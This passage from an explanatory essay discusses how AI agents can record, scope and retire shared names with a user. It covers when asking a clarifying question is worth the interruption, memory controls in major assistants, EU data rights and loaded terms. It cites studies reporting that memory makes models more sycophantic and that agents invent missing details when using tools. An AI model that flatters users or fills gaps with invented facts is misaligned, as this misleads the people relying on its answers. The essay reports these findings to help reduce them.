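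The scope field addresses a problem Yang and colleagues found in shared agents, which may keep conventions "without preserving the conditions under which they were valid". In tests by Chao and colleagues, models often failed to notice that a remembered fact had changed. Recording the date of the last confirmation lets ordinary software check whether anyone has modified the file since then, so less depends on the model noticing.

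This record is a proposal, and the evidence for its fields comes from separate experiments. Eight fields also take up more of the context window than one line, and a model may fail to use some of them. The software should fill in names and dates from the session, so that the model has to determine only the meaning and scope.

### From proposal to retirement

When the analyst writes "Let's use the clean file from here on", the agent saves the record with the status "proposed". It then replies that it will run the totals on the clean file, `sales_v2.csv`. Including the path lets her object if the agent has the wrong file, which she couldn't do if it only repeated her phrase. Once she carries on without objecting, the agent changes the status to "active".

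Each later use can add to the count of successes only if there is some sign that the agent opened the right table. For example, she might compare a total with her own figures.

On Wednesday, corrected March data arrive. The entry's scope is "until new data arrive", so the software can change its status to "in doubt" before anyone uses the name again. On Thursday, the analyst asks for totals on "the clean file", and the agent has to decide whether to ask which table she means. If she means the corrected one, the agent records Thursday as the end date for the old meaning and starts a new entry.

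After the March work is finished, the agent uses the record only to interpret old messages. If the analyst says "the clean file" again in June, the agent should not assume she means the same table.

### When is a question worth the interruption?

A simple rule can guide the agent on Thursday. It should ask when

chance that the convention is wrong × cost of acting on it wrongly > cost of the question.

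Suppose a question takes the analyst one minute to read and answer. Wrong totals take 30 minutes to put right if they go straight to her manager, but if they go only to her, she can have them rerun in five. The table applies the rule to invented cases.

| Situation | Chance of error | Cost of error | Expected cost of acting | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary request, totals go to her manager | 10% | 30 minutes | 3 minutes | Ask |
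| Ordinary request, totals go only to her | 10% | 5 minutes | 30 seconds | Act and state the assumption |
| She confirmed the name an hour ago, totals go to her manager | 2% | 30 minutes | 36 seconds | Act and state the assumption |
| Corrected data have just arrived, totals go only to her | 50% | 5 minutes | 2.5 minutes | Ask |

The agent can state its assumption in one short sentence, such as "These totals use Monday's table, without Wednesday's corrections." This reduces the time lost to a mistake only if she reads it in time. By showing her the totals before it sends them, the agent can sometimes cut that loss from 30 minutes to five.

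Developers give their models similar advice. In the 2025 editions of its Model Spec, a public guide to model behavior, OpenAI tells its models to weigh the consequences of a wrong assumption against the burden of asking. They should usually attempt the task unless a mistake would be too serious or the request is too unclear. In the constitution it published in January 2026, Anthropic tells Claude to look for the most plausible reading of a request and to ask when the request is genuinely ambiguous.

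Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, use a more general version of the rule, in which

value of a question = expected result after the answer − expected result of acting now.

The agent asks the question expected to save the most time, provided it saves more than it takes, then repeats the calculation. When an answer would remove all doubt, this is the same as the simple rule. A vague question saves less time. If the analyst replies "the usual one" and half the risk remains, a question that could have saved three minutes saves only a minute and a half.

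Dong and colleagues tested this method with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on a guessing game, medical diagnosis, flight choices and online shopping. It did at least as well as the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. But the researchers set the value of a good result in advance, such as by making a correct diagnosis worth ten times as much as correctly guessing an animal. An agent seldom knows the stakes of a user's work so exactly.

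### What the rule leaves out

The rule depends on the agent's own estimates, which may be poor. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on customer service and shopping tasks with simulated users who revealed their preferences only when asked. One method, adapted from Dong and colleagues, let the agent ask only if it estimated that the benefit would exceed a set threshold. These agents took up slightly more of the users' attention and scored slightly lower on the tasks than agents that could ask freely.

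A plain limit of one to three questions worked better. The measured demand on users' attention fell by 36% to 73%, and agents kept 86% to 94% of their task scores. This measure added a penalty for questions that were hard to read or that the agent could have avoided. A language model judged both, and people who compared conversations with equal numbers of questions agreed with the resulting ranking 75% of the time.

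A user who has already answered four questions will probably resent the fifth more than the first, but the rule treats each question as a separate minute. Zhang and colleagues reduced repetition by having the agent check each proposed question against a record of the user's earlier answers. This cut the demand on users' attention by another 13% and barely changed task scores. Without the record, the same check lowered both the scores and the judged value of the questions. The record kept users' own words separate from what the agent had found with its tools, so that the agent wouldn't treat finding a larger size in stock as evidence that the customer wanted it.

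A question can also be worth more than the rule suggests, because a stored answer may settle many later uses of a name. Its value also depends on when the agent asks. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) points out that every action an agent takes on a wrong assumption adds to the wasted work. A question may save hours if the agent asks it before a long job starts, but little if it asks near the end.

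Hidden errors are harder to handle because the agent never learns that its estimate of the risk was too low. A mistake that someone discovers months later may also do far more harm than five minutes of lost time.

Asking can even make other errors harder to spot. In *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), 180 people used an assistant for everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock. Half got an answer directly, and the other half first answered two questions about their preferences. Two of the three answers each person got broke a stated requirement, for instance by proposing a two-week wait for a lock that had to be in place within one week.

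| | Without questions | With questions |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent reviewing an answer | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Correct answers accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty answers accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |

Some of the extra acceptance is reasonable, because answers that followed questions fit people's preferences better. But people who had answered questions were less likely to point out an error in a part of the decision the assistant had asked about (23%) than in one it hadn't (37%). They may have taken a question about installation as a sign that the assistant was handling that part correctly.

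If the same thing happens with the analyst, asking which file she means could lead her to check the totals less carefully. Suppose there is a 5% chance of an unrelated error that would waste two hours if she missed it. A 13-point rise in missed errors would then add about 47 seconds, on average, to the minute the question takes. The agent could offset this by reporting something she can check quickly, such as the number of rows it used.

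### Do models ask when they should?

A rule for when to ask won't help if a model responds as though it has already understood. *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues, 2023) gave GPT-3.5 the beginnings of real conversations and had it write the next message as a teacher, an emotional supporter or a person asking for donations. Its messages were 77.5% less likely than people's to contain a clarifying question, a follow-up question or a simple acknowledgment. In a comparison of training stages, training on people's preferences between replies reduced these behaviors further. When a prompt encouraged questions, GPT-3.5 asked more follow-up questions than human supporters did, but often at different points in the conversation.

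In *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025) studied logs of real use and found that models asked for clarification a third as often as users did, in 2% of their turns compared with 6%. But human assistants in a separate set of conversations also asked for clarification in only 2% of their turns, so a low rate alone doesn't show that models ask too little.

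Users corrected a misunderstanding in 18% of their turns with models and 3% of their turns with human assistants, although the two groups had different kinds of conversations. Misunderstandings also tended to persist. In one set of logs, 12% of first turns showed signs of a misunderstanding, but after one such turn the chance of another was 30%.

The same researchers built a test that mixed clear requests with ones that seemed likely to need a question or a follow-up. Models handled 96% of the clear requests correctly but only 2% of the others. The scoring is strict. For example, a model that suggests a name for a technical blog fails if it doesn't also ask a follow-up question, though many users would be happy with the suggestion.

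These models are old, and some newer ones ask much better questions. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra and Grok 4.6 gained more than twice as much from each unit of users' attention as any other model. How often a model asked questions didn't predict how much it gained.

Still, other recent work finds that agents ask too little. In *AM-Bench* (2026), agents seldom asked when the limits on a task were unclear, such as which data they could use or which changes needed approval, and they complied with those limits less well. *AgentAbstain* (2026) cites a study in which ten models asked too little and the problem grew worse as conversations got longer, which suggests it could be serious in long collaborations. The paper also cites evidence that agents tend to invent missing details when they use a tool.

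Telling a model to ask more questions isn't enough. Li, Wu and Meng (2026) found in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* that prompted models either asked about every request or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information. They propose training models with separate rewards for deciding when to ask and for asking a useful question.

A good question is one whose answer could change what the agent does. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) tests this with planning tasks in which only the user knows certain facts. A program calculates how much each hidden fact could change the best plan, and some facts don't change it at all. The analyst's agent can do something similar when the calculation is quick. If it runs the totals on both Monday's table and the corrected one and the results match, it doesn't need to ask which table she meant.

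An agent that doesn't ask may still have noticed the ambiguity. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) distinguishes agents that state an assumption and continue from agents that show no sign of noticing a problem. A test that counts only questions would treat both as failures, even though the analyst can correct a stated assumption.

### What users can see, correct and delete

The analyst can also correct the agent's memory directly. The table compares the controls that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google describe in their help pages for personal accounts. Some of these controls depend on the user's plan and region.

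| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| See | A summary that may omit details, and sources under some replies | A list of topics that the user can open and read | A list of items the user asked it to save, and a label on replies that used them |
| Correct | Edit the summary or a saved memory, or state the correction in a chat | Edit a topic, or state the correction in a chat | Edit a saved item |
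| Delete | Remove a saved memory, and separately its original chat, file or app connection | Remove one topic or reset everything | Remove a saved item |
| Separate by project | An optional memory limited to one project | A memory for each project, with a setting that separates it from the rest of the account | Notebooks that group chats, files and instructions |

Some of these controls do less than their names suggest. ChatGPT's "Don't mention this again" makes ChatGPT less likely to bring something up but leaves the original source in place. In Gemini, turning personalization off for one chat doesn't stop that chat from influencing later ones. Google's *Try notebooks in Gemini to easily keep track of projects* presents notebooks as a dedicated space for organizing material on a topic, which isn't the same as a separate memory.

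Conventions can also be harder to correct in shared projects. According to OpenAI's *Projects in ChatGPT*, a shared project can't use members' personal memories from outside it, which keeps their other conventions out. But ChatGPT can draw on every member's chats within the project, and users can't view a list of what the project remembers. If a colleague's meaning of "the clean file" affects the analyst's results, she has no entry to correct. She could ask the colleague to delete the chat, since members can delete only their own, or add a definition to the project's instructions if she has permission to edit them.

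The controls apply to the text of a memory or to whole chats and projects. A user who wants a convention to expire has to write the expiry condition into the memory, as in "'The clean file' means `sales_v2.csv` until the April data arrive." The model still has to detect when the condition has been met.

### Rights to correction and erasure

People in the European Union also have legal rights over stored data, whatever settings a product offers. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information relating to an identifiable person, which probably includes a note that this analyst calls a certain table "the clean file". She can ask for a copy of her data under Article 15 and have inaccurate data corrected under Article 16. Article 17 lets her have data erased in certain cases, for example when the organization no longer needs it or she withdraws the consent the organization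 relied on. The organization, which will often be her employer if she uses the agent at work, normally has a month to respond.

In *Nowak* (2017), a case about an exam script under the law that preceded the GDPR, the EU's Court of Justice held that the accuracy of data depends on its purpose. A candidate's wrong answers are still accurate data because they correctly record what the candidate wrote. By the same reasoning, an old meaning of "the clean file" is accurate as a record of what the name meant in March, but inaccurate if it is presented as current. Storing a status and an end date with each convention would make that difference clear.

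The court also held that the examiner's comments were personal data of both the candidate and the examiner. A record of who proposed a name and who accepted it can also concern two people. If the analyst wants the record erased but a colleague still relies on it, the organization may have to remove the analyst's own name and keep the definition.

### When should an agent decline a term?

An agent may have reason not to use a name even when the name is clear and current. Suppose the analyst starts calling a folder of disputed invoices "the fake invoices". The agent needs to know the phrase to open the right folder, but using it in an email to the auditors would accuse a supplier of fraud.

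Agreeing on a name usually means agreeing on a way of seeing the thing, so using a loaded name can lead an agent to accept the claim it implies. When the analyst asks, "How much have we lost to the fake invoices?", her question assumes there was fraud. *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know* (2025), a study of political questions based on false assumptions, argues that a model shouldn't silently accept such an assumption. If the model can't verify it, it should make that clear.

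Stored information about a user may make a model more sycophantic, meaning that it agrees too readily or echoes the user's viewpoint. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain and Park, 2025) tested models with two weeks of real conversations from 38 people. Memory profiles caused the largest increases in excessive agreement, including 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some models also agreed more when the added text was artificial, so the effect isn't only due to adopting a particular person's views. Models became more likely to echo a user's viewpoint only when they could infer it accurately.

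*Recalling Too Well* (2026) found that models were more sycophantic when they used memory systems than when they read the earlier chats directly. Much of the increase came from the step that extracts short notes from a conversation. Overconfident notes may be part of the reason, since "I suspect some of these are fake" could become "The folder contains fake invoices."

*PersistBench* identifies three kinds of memory that can lead to such agreement: strong beliefs, claims of expertise and preferences tied to the user's identity. Its memories contain plainly false or extreme views, so the test shows what can go wrong more than how often it does. None of these studies tested agreed names. An agreed name might influence a model less than a stated belief does, or it might have more influence because it comes up in every request.

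On the other hand, users have a strong claim to be addressed in their own terms. Someone who calls a former partner "my abuser" may be hurt if the agent keeps writing "your former partner", and the substitute isn't neutral, since it leaves out what she considers most important. An agent that corrects people's vocabulary also makes them translate between their words and its own. Because people tend to adopt a model's wording, one model's preferred terms could spread to many users.

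The developers' principles support both sides. Anthropic's constitution asks Claude to respect people's choices about their own lives, avoid sycophancy and, by default, prefer neutral terms to loaded ones on contested subjects. OpenAI's Model Spec says that the way a user phrases an objective question shouldn't change the facts in the answer.

OpenAI's principle suggests that the agent can use the analyst's name for the folder with her as long as its answers would be the same if she had called it "the disputed invoices". If she asks how much the company has lost, the agent should give the total in dispute and point out that nobody has yet established fraud. For readers who haven't agreed to the name, it should use the neutral description and tell the analyst why. The scope field can record this decision: "Use with the analyst only; elsewhere write 'the disputed invoices' until the review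 is finished."
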